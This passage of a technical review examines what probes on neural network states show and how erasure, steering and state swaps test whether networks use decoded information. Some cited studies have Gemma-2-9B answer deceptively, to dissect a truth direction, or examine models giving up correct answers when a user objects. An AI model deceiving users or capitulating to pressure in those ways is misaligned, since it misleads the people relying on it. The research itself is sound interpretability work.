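Under the last rule, a network could solve the task by detecting c alone. Probes detected c well above chance in all four cases, including under the noise rule, where c is useless for the task. The probes did worse on networks with fewer hidden units, although the networks' accuracy on the task hardly changed between 10 and 600 units. Smaller networks therefore seem to retain less information that the task doesn't require. Larger probes were not reliably better, so probe capacity doesn't explain the result.

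### When the probe is right and the output is wrong

Most of these networks did their task reasonably well. In more striking cases, a probe finds the right answer in a state from which the network produces a wrong one. *Structured but Silent* (2026) traces such reports to Azaria and Mitchell (2023), who found that a model's states tracked whether a statement was true even when its output was overconfident in a falsehood.

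In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) gave eight language models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, questions about cause and effect in fictional worlds. In one world, smoking prevents lung cancer, so the evidence in the prompt contradicts common sense. They trained linear probes on the models' states at the last token of the prompt, using only questions where evidence and common sense agree. On 80 questions where the two conflict, the frozen probes gave the answer supported by the evidence at least 96.9% of the time in every model. The models' own yes-or-no answers were correct only 35% to 52.5% of the time, and larger models did no better.

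Evidence and common sense agreed in all the fitting data, so the probes could have learned to track either. Their success on questions where the two conflict rules out common sense, but they could still have tracked the form of the question, since the paired prompts asked either whether the first thing causes the second or whether the second causes the first. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that their labels are partly confounded with this format. They rely instead on six families of controlled questions, which separate direct causes from common causes and mere correlation. On these, a probe on a 14-billion-parameter model was right every time, but so was the model's stated answer, so the best-controlled questions support the probe without showing a gap between what it decodes and what the model answers.

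In Goel and colleagues' arithmetic problems, the probes detected only that an earlier step was wrong, not what the right value was. Even without a planted error, the four models that answered directly solved only 23% to 31% of the problems, so many failures may reflect a lack of skill rather than unused information. In one test, the researchers had the models rewrite the suspect step. The probes then signaled an error on 32% to 39% of the prompts instead of 96% to 100%, but the models' answers did not improve in proportion. Goel and colleagues take this as evidence that the decoded direction does not necessarily cause the wrong answers, but the evidence is fairly weak because the rewritten step came from the same unreliable model and could itself be wrong.

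The gap between a probe's accuracy and the model's can be even larger when the decoded variable is only part of the solution. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied a task about closing nested brackets. In Gemma-2-9B, a probe recovered the number of open brackets 82% of the time, while the model solved none of the problems. They conclude that the model had the right internal state but lacked a way to turn it into an answer. However, closing a sequence such as "([{" also requires information about the type and order of the brackets, which the probe did not measure.

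A gap can also come from comparing two different kinds of score. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) used a Qwen model to distinguish hazardous cases from benign ones. It reports a 53-point gap between a linear probe's AUROC of 98.2% and the model's output, which flagged 65 of 144 hazards, or 45%. The share of hazards caught depends on where one draws the line between "hazard" and "no hazard", but the AUROC does not. A model that ranked the cases as well as the probe did could still miss half the hazards if its threshold for flagging them was too high.

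### Did the network fail, or did the probe finish the job?

The usual interpretation of these results is that the network encodes the answer but does not use it. Alternatively, the network may encode only the information needed to compute the answer, and the probe, which was trained on correct labels, computes it.

Suppose the right answer is "yes" if at least two of three conditions hold, and the state contains one activation for each condition, equal to +1 if it holds and −1 if not. A linear probe that adds the three activations is always right. If the network looks only at the first condition, and all eight combinations are equally common, the network is right 75% of the time. No part of the network counts the conditions, so the state contains the answer only in the sense that a weighted sum of its activations can produce it.

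One way to tell these interpretations apart is to look for the answer in the network's output scores, without a probe. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) did this for models tested on whether a conclusion follows from its premises. The difference between a model's scores for "YES" and "NO" ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887. In a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the direction that the output step reads separated the two classes 75% as well as the best probe direction. At 4 billion parameters, the two directions performed indistinguishably. The models had therefore used the information to compute their scores, and lost it only when converting those scores into a word.

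For example, if a model's "YES" score exceeds its "NO" score by 3 for every valid conclusion and by 1 for every invalid one, the model always answers "YES" and is right half the time. Yet the difference between the scores perfectly separates valid conclusions from invalid ones, and raising the threshold for that difference from 0 to 2 would make every answer correct.

A misplaced threshold doesn't seem to explain the results in *Causal Tongue-Tie*. Ding and Zhang report that the model still failed about as badly after Platt scaling, a standard way of recalibrating a classifier's scores. When they applied the model's output step directly to the states at earlier layers, it was right only 50% to 58.3% of the time, so the information there was not yet in the form of an answer.

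Other results suggest that the models could at least work out the answer. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.988 when asked to choose between two labelled arrows, one for each causal direction, but only 0.263 when asked a plain question about causes. But a different prompt produces different internal states, so success with arrows doesn't establish what the model computed when given the plain question.

Ding and Zhang also edited the states. Removing the decoded direction at layer 27 nearly eliminated the difference between the model's outputs for paired questions, while removing a random direction did not. By the causal definition, the model therefore uses something along that direction. But they ran this test on 30 pairs in which evidence and common sense agree, where there was no gap to explain. On questions where the two conflict, shifting the state along the direction changed accuracy by at most 2.5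 points.

These studies seem to involve several different failures, and "the model knows but doesn't say" describes only some of them. It is most convincing when the network's own output scores contain the answer, and least convincing when the probe decodes only an ingredient of the answer. A probe that works when the output is wrong doesn't show which failure occurred. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) found that probes could locate an artificial disturbance in a model's activations even when the model reported the wrong location, but it declines to infer that the model bases its reports on the features the probes decode. Inspecting a probe's weights doesn't help much either, because Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) found in *Decodability is Not Causality* that the features most closely aligned with a truth probe need not be those that drive the model's behaviour.

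### Features that matter but barely show

Conversely, a variable can matter a great deal to the output but be hard to see in the layer. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to report two features of its input, an easy linear one and a hard, highly non-linear one. The network made no errors on either feature when tested on new inputs. Both features had the same role in the layer just before the output, since the final step was a linear classification for each. Yet the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in that layer's states, and the hard one for only about 5%.

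The strength of a signal is a poor guide to its importance for the output. In a simplified case, suppose a layer holds 3e and d, where e and d are each +1 or −1, and the network outputs the signs of both. Reversing either number reverses one output, so the two matter equally. But 3e has a variance of 9 and d has a variance of 1, so e accounts for 90% of the total variance. If a researcher adds noise with a standard deviation of 1, the sign of 3e is still right 99.9% of the time, while the sign of d is right only 84% of the time.

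Lampinen and colleagues attribute the bias to two main causes. The first is that networks tend to learn easy features first, and whatever they learn first takes up more of the variance. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The second is that a network can compute a non-linear feature in several non-equivalent ways. The two-bit network from earlier computes XOR with a layer that merges the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), whereas another network could merge (0, 0) and (1, 1). Each layer loses a distinction that the other keeps, so no function can convert the states of one into those of the other. When a large layer mixes such solutions, the variance due to the feature is spread over many dimensions.

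When easy features dominate a network's representations, comparisons between networks can mislead. Representational similarity analysis, a common method in neuroscience, compares two systems by checking whether the same pairs of inputs have similar representations in both. By this measure, a network trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked almost the same as one trained only on the easy feature, and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. Networks trained on identical sets of hard tasks resembled one another less than they resembled networks trained on easy tasks with the same inputs. Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers and convolutional networks, and say the biases generally persist across training algorithms.

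A system can compute with a variable that no ordinary probe would find. Homomorphic encryption proves this in an extreme case, because it lets a computer carry out any calculation on encrypted data without decrypting it. The computation uses every intermediate result, but none can be decoded in any simple way without the key. This method is generally too slow to be practical, which may hint at why trained networks tend to use simpler formats.

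The same small network also shows how much of a layer can go unused. Its output step uses only two directions of the state, one per feature, so Lampinen and colleagues note that variation in all the other dimensions has no effect on behaviour. They don't conclude that analysing states is futile, since the easy features that stand out do play a causal role. But they compare studying only those features to searching under a streetlight, because it may miss much of the computation.

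### Who receives the signal

Neuroscientists and philosophers have long debated whether decodable information counts as representation. Several hold that a state represents something only if a later process uses the information it carries.

de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016), in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, start from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, in which a signal passes from a transmitter through a channel to a receiver. They imagine a thermostat connected to a heater by a wire. In one design, the heater is on as long as current flows. In another, each pulse of current switches it from on to off or back, so the effect of a pulse also depends on the heater's current state. Someone who measured only the wire could not tell what the current signifies without knowing how the heater responds to it.

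De-Wit and colleagues argue that most brain imaging treats the experimenter as the receiver, when the question is what the rest of the brain can receive. A classifier for the orientation of a striped image may combine signals from the whole primary visual cortex (V1). Each neuron in the next area, V2, takes input from only a small region of V1, so it is doubtful that any of them could combine the same signals. V1 also contains a map of the visual field, from which an observer can work out where objects are. One patient with brain damage has such a map but is severely impaired at judging where objects are relative to one another. De-Wit and colleagues therefore call what a classifier finds "potential information".

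Researchers know far more about the receivers in an artificial network than about those in a brain. In a transformer, the feed-forward part of the next layer takes the whole state at its position as input, so any information a linear probe finds in that state is also available to the next layer. The objection about V1 and V2 therefore does not apply here, but a component can still receive a number and give it no weight, as in the (u, v) layer.

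Ritchie and colleagues argue that even simple linear classifiers don't show which information the brain uses, because they are "informationally greedy" and exploit any difference between conditions, whether or not the brain does. Neuroscientists had favoured these classifiers because a single neuron could plausibly compute a weighted sum, so the brain should be able to read whatever a linear classifier can. In one brain-imaging study, a classifier identified visual motion with 86% accuracy from V1 but only 65% from V5/MT+, the area known to specialise in motion, so ranking areas by accuracy would have wrongly identified V1 as the specialised area.

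One remedy is to check whether decoding predicts behaviour. Williams and colleagues asked people to classify shapes in a scanner and found decodable information about shape in several visual areas. The lateral occipital cortex was the only area where this information tracked whether people answered correctly. De-Wit and colleagues and Ritchie and colleagues welcome this kind of evidence but consider it insufficient, because a region can hold information that merely correlates with what the brain uses, as v correlates with u when they agree in 90% of sentences.

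Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns the idea into criteria for language models. The activations must carry information about the variable, and the system must use that information to perform its task. Harding adds a criterion about misrepresentation, arguing that a representation should help explain failures as well as successes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts nearly the same information criterion and a closely related use criterion, but rejects the misrepresentation criterion and prefers an account that doesn't depend on a particular task. On either view, v carries information but doesn't represent anything for a network that only chooses between "arrive" and "arrives".

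None of these critics wants to abandon decoding. For some purposes the experimenter is the receiver of the information, as when doctors look for signs of consciousness in a coma patient's brain activity. Similarly, a probe that detects corrupted context could warn a person even if the model never uses that information. Ravichander and colleagues add that probes are useful when someone plans to train another system on a network's states, since that system may use information that the original network did not.

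Decoding can also narrow down the possible explanations of how a network works. Proof that a layer lacks some information is also proof that the layer doesn't use it. Ritchie and colleagues suggest combining decoding with a model of how behaviour should depend on brain states. For instance, if people decide faster when the evidence is clearer, their reaction times should be shorter when their brain states are further from a classifier's boundary, and two studies found this pattern. Similarly, Hupkes and colleagues compared two ways a network could work out a sum, and their results favour the one that keeps a running total, although the network could still be computing its answer from something that only correlates with that total.

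## Removing or changing the decoded variable

To test whether a network uses the information that a probe decodes, researchers edit a layer's state, let the remaining layers process it, and see whether the output changes. They can erase the variable, push the state toward a different value of it (steering), or swap in a state from another input. Each method has to change only the variable being tested, and most disputes about the results are about whether it did.

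### Projecting out a probe's direction

The simplest form of erasure removes the part of the state that a probe responds to. If w is the list of a two-way probe's weights and w·h is the weighted sum it computes from the state h, the edited state is

h′ = h − w (w·h) / (w·w)

The sum w·h′ is zero for every input, so the probe now gives them all the same answer.

A new probe may still succeed. Suppose a layer holds two activations,

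x₁ = z + n and x₂ = n

where z is +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and n is unrelated variation with an average of zero. The best probe has a weight of 1 on x₁ and −1 on x₂, because x₁ − x₂ = z. Projecting out this direction turns the state into (n + z/2, n + z/2). The old probe now fails, but half of z remains in x₁, and the projection has moved the other half into x₂, which carried nothing about z before. If n always stays between −½ and ½, a new probe with weights (1, 1) is right every time.

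Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore repeat the step, a method they call iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Fit a linear probe for the variable.
2. Project its direction out of all the states.
3. Fit a new probe to the projected states and project out its direction too.
4. Stop when no new probe beats always guessing the most common answer.

In the example, the second round leaves (0, 0). This erases z, but it also erases n, which later layers might have used for something else.

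Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe word vectors, where a linear classifier could perfectly separate male-associated words from female-associated ones. After 35 rounds of INLP, linear classification accuracy was 49.3%. A small non-linear network still reached 85.0% on the same projected vectors, so INLP had made gender inaccessible to linear probes without removing it.

### Erasing a variable in one step

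A later method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), replaces the repeated fitting with a formula. It relies on a theorem in *LEACE* (2023) that no linear probe can do better than a constant answer on any convex loss if and only if the average state is the same for every value of the variable.

The proof starts with the case where the plural and singular sentences have the same average state. A linear probe's average score on each group is its score on that group's average state, so the two groups have the same average score. If the loss is convex, the probe's average loss on each group is at least the loss at that score. The probe therefore does no better than one that gives this score to every sentence. Conversely, if the average states differ, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at the best constant answer is not zero, so some small change in the weights reduces the loss.

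LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the states as little as possible, in terms of mean squared distance. The formula is

h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

where μ is the average state. The matrix W rescales the centred states so that they vary equally in all directions, P keeps only the part that correlates with the variable, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

In the example, the average plural state is (1, 0) and the average singular state is (−1, 0). If n is independent of z, the formula reduces to subtracting (x₁ − x₂) × (1, 0). LEACE thus measures z with the probe's weights, (1, −1), but subtracts it in the direction of the difference between the averages, (1, 0). The result is (n, n), with z completely removed and n intact in both activations.

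*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that LEACE removes at most one direction for a variable with two values. INLP often removes many more than it needs to. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds of INLP with a single projection along the difference between class averages. The single projection was enough to prevent linear probes from decoding the variable, and the later INLP rounds had about the same further effect as random projections.

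The guarantee covers the average loss over the whole dataset, but not within every subgroup. Ravfogel and colleagues note that gender may be undecodable across all professions and still decodable among nurses. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, the guarantee also does not cover AUROC. For instance, if the states in one class are 0, 0 and 3 and those in the other are all 1, both classes average 1, but a random state from the second class is higher than a random state from the first with probability 2/3.

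### Steering, and why probe weights can point the wrong way

Steering adds a multiple of some direction v to the state:

h′ = h + αv

Researchers often take v from a probe's weights, but the weights are for reading a variable from the layer, which can differ from how the layer encodes it. In the example, changing a sentence from singular to plural raises z by 2 and so adds (2, 0) to the state. Adding the probe's weights, (1, −1), also raises the probe's score by 2, but it raises x₁ by 1 and lowers x₂ by 1. A later unit that reads only x₁ then receives half the intended change, and a unit that reads only x₂ changes even though grammatical number should not affect it.

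Haufe and colleagues (2014) analysed this problem in brain recordings. The probe gives x₂ as large a weight as x₁, although x₂ carries nothing about z, because it needs x₂ to cancel the noise in x₁. A large weight is therefore not evidence that an activation carries the variable. Their correction multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the activations. If n has variance s², the calculation is

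(1 + s²) × 1 + s² × (−1) = 1 for x₁

s² × 1 + s² × (−1) = 0 for x₂

The result, (1, 0), is the encoding direction, which is also the direction of the difference between the class averages. This direction still doesn't show which activations the later layers use.

### Swapping states between inputs

In a swap, the researcher runs the network on one input, saves a layer state, and inserts it at the same place in a run on another input. For subject number, the inputs could be "The letter from the bank" and "The letters from the bank". If inserting the state for "letters" into the singular sentence makes the network give "arrive" a higher probability than "arrives", something in that state affects the verb form.

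A whole-state swap uses a state that the network produced, so it doesn't depend on finding the right direction for the variable. But the swap transfers everything in that state, so the researcher has to choose inputs that differ as little as possible apart from the variable. Mehrafarin and Konstas used such swaps to identify their recovering states.

Researchers can also swap only the part of the state along one direction. If v has length 1, the edited state for input B is

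h_B + v (v·h_A − v·h_B)

This targets the variable more narrowly, but only if v is the right direction.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used erasure to test whether BERT needs various grammatical properties to predict words. They used INLP to erase one property at a time from BERT's last-layer states, then passed the edited states to the output step. In the main experiment, the input included the word BERT had to predict, and its accuracy without any edit was about 94%.

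Since removing any part of a state can do damage, their first control removed an equal number of random directions. The results, in percent, were:

| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
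| Part of speech, 12 tags | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes decoded phrase boundaries far better than chance, but erasing the boundary information did not harm the model's performance. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from erasure was close to zero (about −0.09, p = 0.87). Elazar and colleagues concluded that a probe's accuracy on a property doesn't indicate how much the model relies on that property.

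The phrase boundaries support that conclusion better than the correlation does. Ranking the properties by damage gives the same order as ranking them by the number of directions removed. For dependency labels, INLP removed 738 of the 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random ones did nearly as much damage. If we measure each property's importance by how much more damage erasure does than random removal, dependency labels drop from first place to fourth, and the correlation with probe accuracy rises to about 0.58. With only six properties, a rank correlation needs to be around 0.89 to be statistically significant, so neither correlation establishes whether importance and probe accuracy are related. Belinkov also cites a contrary result from Lovering and colleagues (2021), who found that models were more likely to make predictions consistent with a property if it was easy to extract, as measured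 by description length.

A second control tested whether INLP had removed more than the intended property. Elazar and colleagues attached the correct label to each edited state, as a learned vector of 32 numbers, and retrained the output step. Accuracy returned to roughly its original level or higher for most properties, but only to 73.8% for dependency labels, so erasing those had also removed other useful information. This control is lenient because retraining with the labels improves accuracy by three or four points even without erasure.

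The result for the 12 part-of-speech tags is the most convincing because BERT made the expected kind of errors. After erasure, it replaced "and", "of" and "a" with words like "rotate", "say" and "final". It predicted a noun or verb for 3,982 of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, up from 200 before erasure.

Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment with the target word hidden, which is closer to how BERT was trained. Accuracy was about 57% without any edit. Erasing the 12 tags lowered it to 33.3%, compared with 54.6% for random removal. For dependency labels, accuracy was 4.7% after either erasure or random removal, so this version provides no evidence that BERT's output step uses them.

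### Correcting a network's verb agreement

In other experiments, edits guided by a probe changed the output in the predicted way. *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) studied subject–verb agreement in a recurrent network. When the network produced the wrong verb form, probes often showed that information about the subject's number was already corrupted at the subject, several words before the verb. The researchers therefore paused the network after the subject, changed its state slightly so that the probe's prediction moved toward the correct number, and then ran it on the rest of the sentence.

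In "An official estimate issued in 2003", the network had assigned a slightly higher probability to "suggest" than to "suggests". After the edit, it assigned the higher probability to "suggests". Across the test set, accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense sentences with the same grammar. The edit also made the correct number easier to decode at later words, including from parts of the network that the edit had not directly changed.

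The results support the claim that the network uses what the probe decodes, but the samples are small. The set had 41 ordinary sentences and 369 nonsense ones, so the improvements amount to about 3 and 18 sentences, respectively. The edit left most errors uncorrected, and Giulianelli and colleagues did not report a comparison with random edits of the same size.

### Editing an Othello board

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random but legal games of Othello, in which two players place discs on a 64-square board and flip each other's discs. The network's input was only lists of moves, such as "E3", and it learned to predict a legal next move with an error rate of 0.01%. Non-linear probes decoded whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate as low as 1.7%.

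Li and colleagues adjusted the layer state by gradient descent until the probe decoded one disc as black instead of white. They repeated the edit at each of the last five layers. If the network uses the board that the probe decodes, it should now predict the moves that are legal on the edited board. They took its top N predictions, where N is the number of legal moves on that board, and counted both the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Over 1,000 cases, the edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. In a second set of 1,000 cases, which used boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

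This is much stronger evidence than a change in a yes-or-no answer. A random disturbance might flip such an answer but would be very unlikely to produce the full set of legal moves for a particular board, especially one that never occurs in training.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) replaced the gradient descent with addition. They found that linear probes work well if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty", then added a multiple of the relevant direction to the state at every layer. Errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's owner, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they removed a disc. Choosing the right variable therefore made the edit simpler and no less effective.

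Even here, the board does not explain everything the network does. Late in the game, the network often computed the correct moves before the layer where probes could first decode the whole board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may also have simpler rules for nearly full boards. But editing the network's representation of the board still worked in late positions, with 0.112 errors on average, so the network seems to use both the board and the simpler rules. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the decoding results to seven language models and reports accuracies of up to 99%.

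### Taking a truth direction apart

A direction can affect behaviour even if the features that best match it have little effect. Tiwari and colleagues told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They then split its layer-20 states into features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each state as a sum of a few active features from a large dictionary (here 16,384). They ranked the features in two ways, by how closely each one's direction matched a truth probe and by how strongly a small change in it would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". Then they removed different sets of features and counted how many answers changed:

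| Removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| The whole truth direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features that ranked high on both lists | 12.1% |
| The 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.8% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

The random features are a weak control, because most features in such a dictionary are inactive on any given input and removing them changes little. The middle two rows give a fairer comparison. The most aligned features made up more of the state than the shared ones (13.9% of its length versus 5.7%), but removing them flipped about half as many answers.

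In a related comparison, Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 features by how much they contributed to the probe's score on actual inputs, which depends on both how active the features are and how well they align with the probe. Removing these features flipped 17.6% of answers. As in Haufe and colleagues' analysis, the probe's weights were much more informative when combined with data on how the activations vary.

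The flips did not make the model more honest. On 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%. These features clearly influence which word the model outputs, but the test doesn't establish that the model uses them to determine whether a statement is true. Subtracting a feature's entire contribution also removes its average, which can push every answer in the same direction. LEACE avoids this by leaving the average state unchanged.

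### Negative controls and failed steering

A negative control repeats the edit where it should have no effect. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) used one in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, which studies why language models abandon correct answers when a user objects. They computed a direction as the average difference between the model's states before it gave in and before it held firm on the same questions. In Qwen2.5-7B, this direction separated the two outcomes with an AUROC of 0.778. Projecting it out at every layer lowered the share of correct answers that the model reversed from 17.8% to 13.0% (95% confidence interval for the change, −8.3 to −1.2 points).

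Aamir and Bin Adil's control was a direction from the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B that had failed their test of decoding quality, with an AUROC of 0.632. Removing it changed the rate by −2.1 points, with an interval from −5.9 to +2.1. They describe this as no effect, but the interval includes the 4.8-point reduction found in the larger 7B model. The control therefore doesn't rule out that removing almost any direction would have helped a little. A random direction in the 7B model would have been a better comparison. Their result for Llama-3.1-8B is more informative because its interval, from −2.0 to +4.8, excludes a 4.8-point reduction. The direction in that model had passed the quality test, but only narrowly, with an AUROC of 0.710.

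Steering sometimes fails even when decoding works well. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) studied a model that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. On logic questions, a probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its tokens. Steering along directions derived from probes did not improve the answers. This is what one would expect if the probe detects signs of successful reasoning that are not part of the reasoning. Kirin compares the signal to a fuel gauge, because pushing the needle doesn't fill the tank. The failure doesn't prove that the model ignores the signal, however, and Kirin limits the conclusion to the methods and strengths tested.

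### Effects that come from something else

An edit can change the output even if the network doesn't use the decoded variable, because the edit may also remove information correlated with that variable. The network in the earlier example chooses a verb from u, the number of the subject, and ignores v, whether the subject is alive. Suppose u and v have the same sign in 90% of sentences, and a researcher erases v with INLP. Even if the first probe puts all its weight on v, the second probe can predict v from u with 90% accuracy, so INLP removes u as well. The network can then no longer choose the verb, and the researcher wrongly concludes that it uses v.

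LEACE does less damage here. It turns the state into (u − 0.8v, 0), and the first number always has the same sign as u, so the verbs stay correct. But in the 90% of sentences where u and v agree, the magnitude of that number falls from 1 to 0.2, so a little noise in later layers could change the output.

Even the first probe is unlikely to isolate the variable. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes a probe that gave weight to other features despite a setup designed to make it as easy as possible to learn only the intended concept.

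Edits can also create states that never occur in normal use. If n in the earlier example always lies between −0.1 and 0.1, adding the probe's weights lowers x₂ to about −1, far outside its usual range. Later layers were never trained on such states, so their response is weak evidence of how they process ordinary ones. The Othello results are reassuring because the network responded to impossible boards in line with the rules of the game.

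Makelov and colleagues (2023) identified a less obvious problem with swapping along a single direction. Suppose a layer holds three activations:

- v equals z, but nothing later reads it.
- q is always 0, but would affect the output if it weren't.
- u equals z, and the network reads it.

A singular sentence gives the state (v, q, u) = (−1, 0, −1), and a plural one gives (1, 0, 1). The output is u + 2q, so it is −1 for the singular sentence and +1 for the plural one. Replacing the singular run's component along the direction that weights v and q equally with the plural run's component changes the singular state to (0, 1, −1). The output is then −1 + 2 = +1, the same as for the plural sentence.

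The direction appears to control the output, but v has no effect on the output and q carries no information about z. The edit activated a dormant pathway through q by using the difference in v. In this example, swapping v and q separately would reveal the problem because neither swap would change the output. Swapping the whole state would also keep q at 0.

### Uses that an edit can miss

An edit that has no effect may have left the information in a form that the network can still use. Linear erasure can fail completely in this way, as in the two-bit network. The average input is (½, ½) whether a XOR b is 0 or 1, so LEACE leaves the inputs unchanged and the next layer still computes XOR perfectly. Information can also survive linear erasure in real data, where a non-linear classifier reached 85.0% accuracy after INLP.

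The network may also have another copy of the information. When Li and colleagues flipped a disc at only one layer of the Othello network, the next layer could change it back, because attention still brought in the old board from earlier positions. In BERT, after Elazar and colleagues erased the 12 part-of-speech tags from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. This is why *LEACE* recommends erasing the variable at every layer in turn, a procedure it calls concept scrubbing.

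Editing a late layer may have no effect because the network has already used the information stored there. Erasing phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer did not reduce accuracy, but erasing them from the middle layers with the target word hidden reduced it somewhat, mainly at layers 5 to 7.

Finally, parts of an edit can cancel each other out. As Tiwari and colleagues removed more of the shared truth features, the share of flipped answers rose to 31% with 96 features removed, then fell to 10% with all 126 removed. The last 30 features pushed the model's preference the opposite way, so testing only the full set would have understated the effect of removing the first 96.
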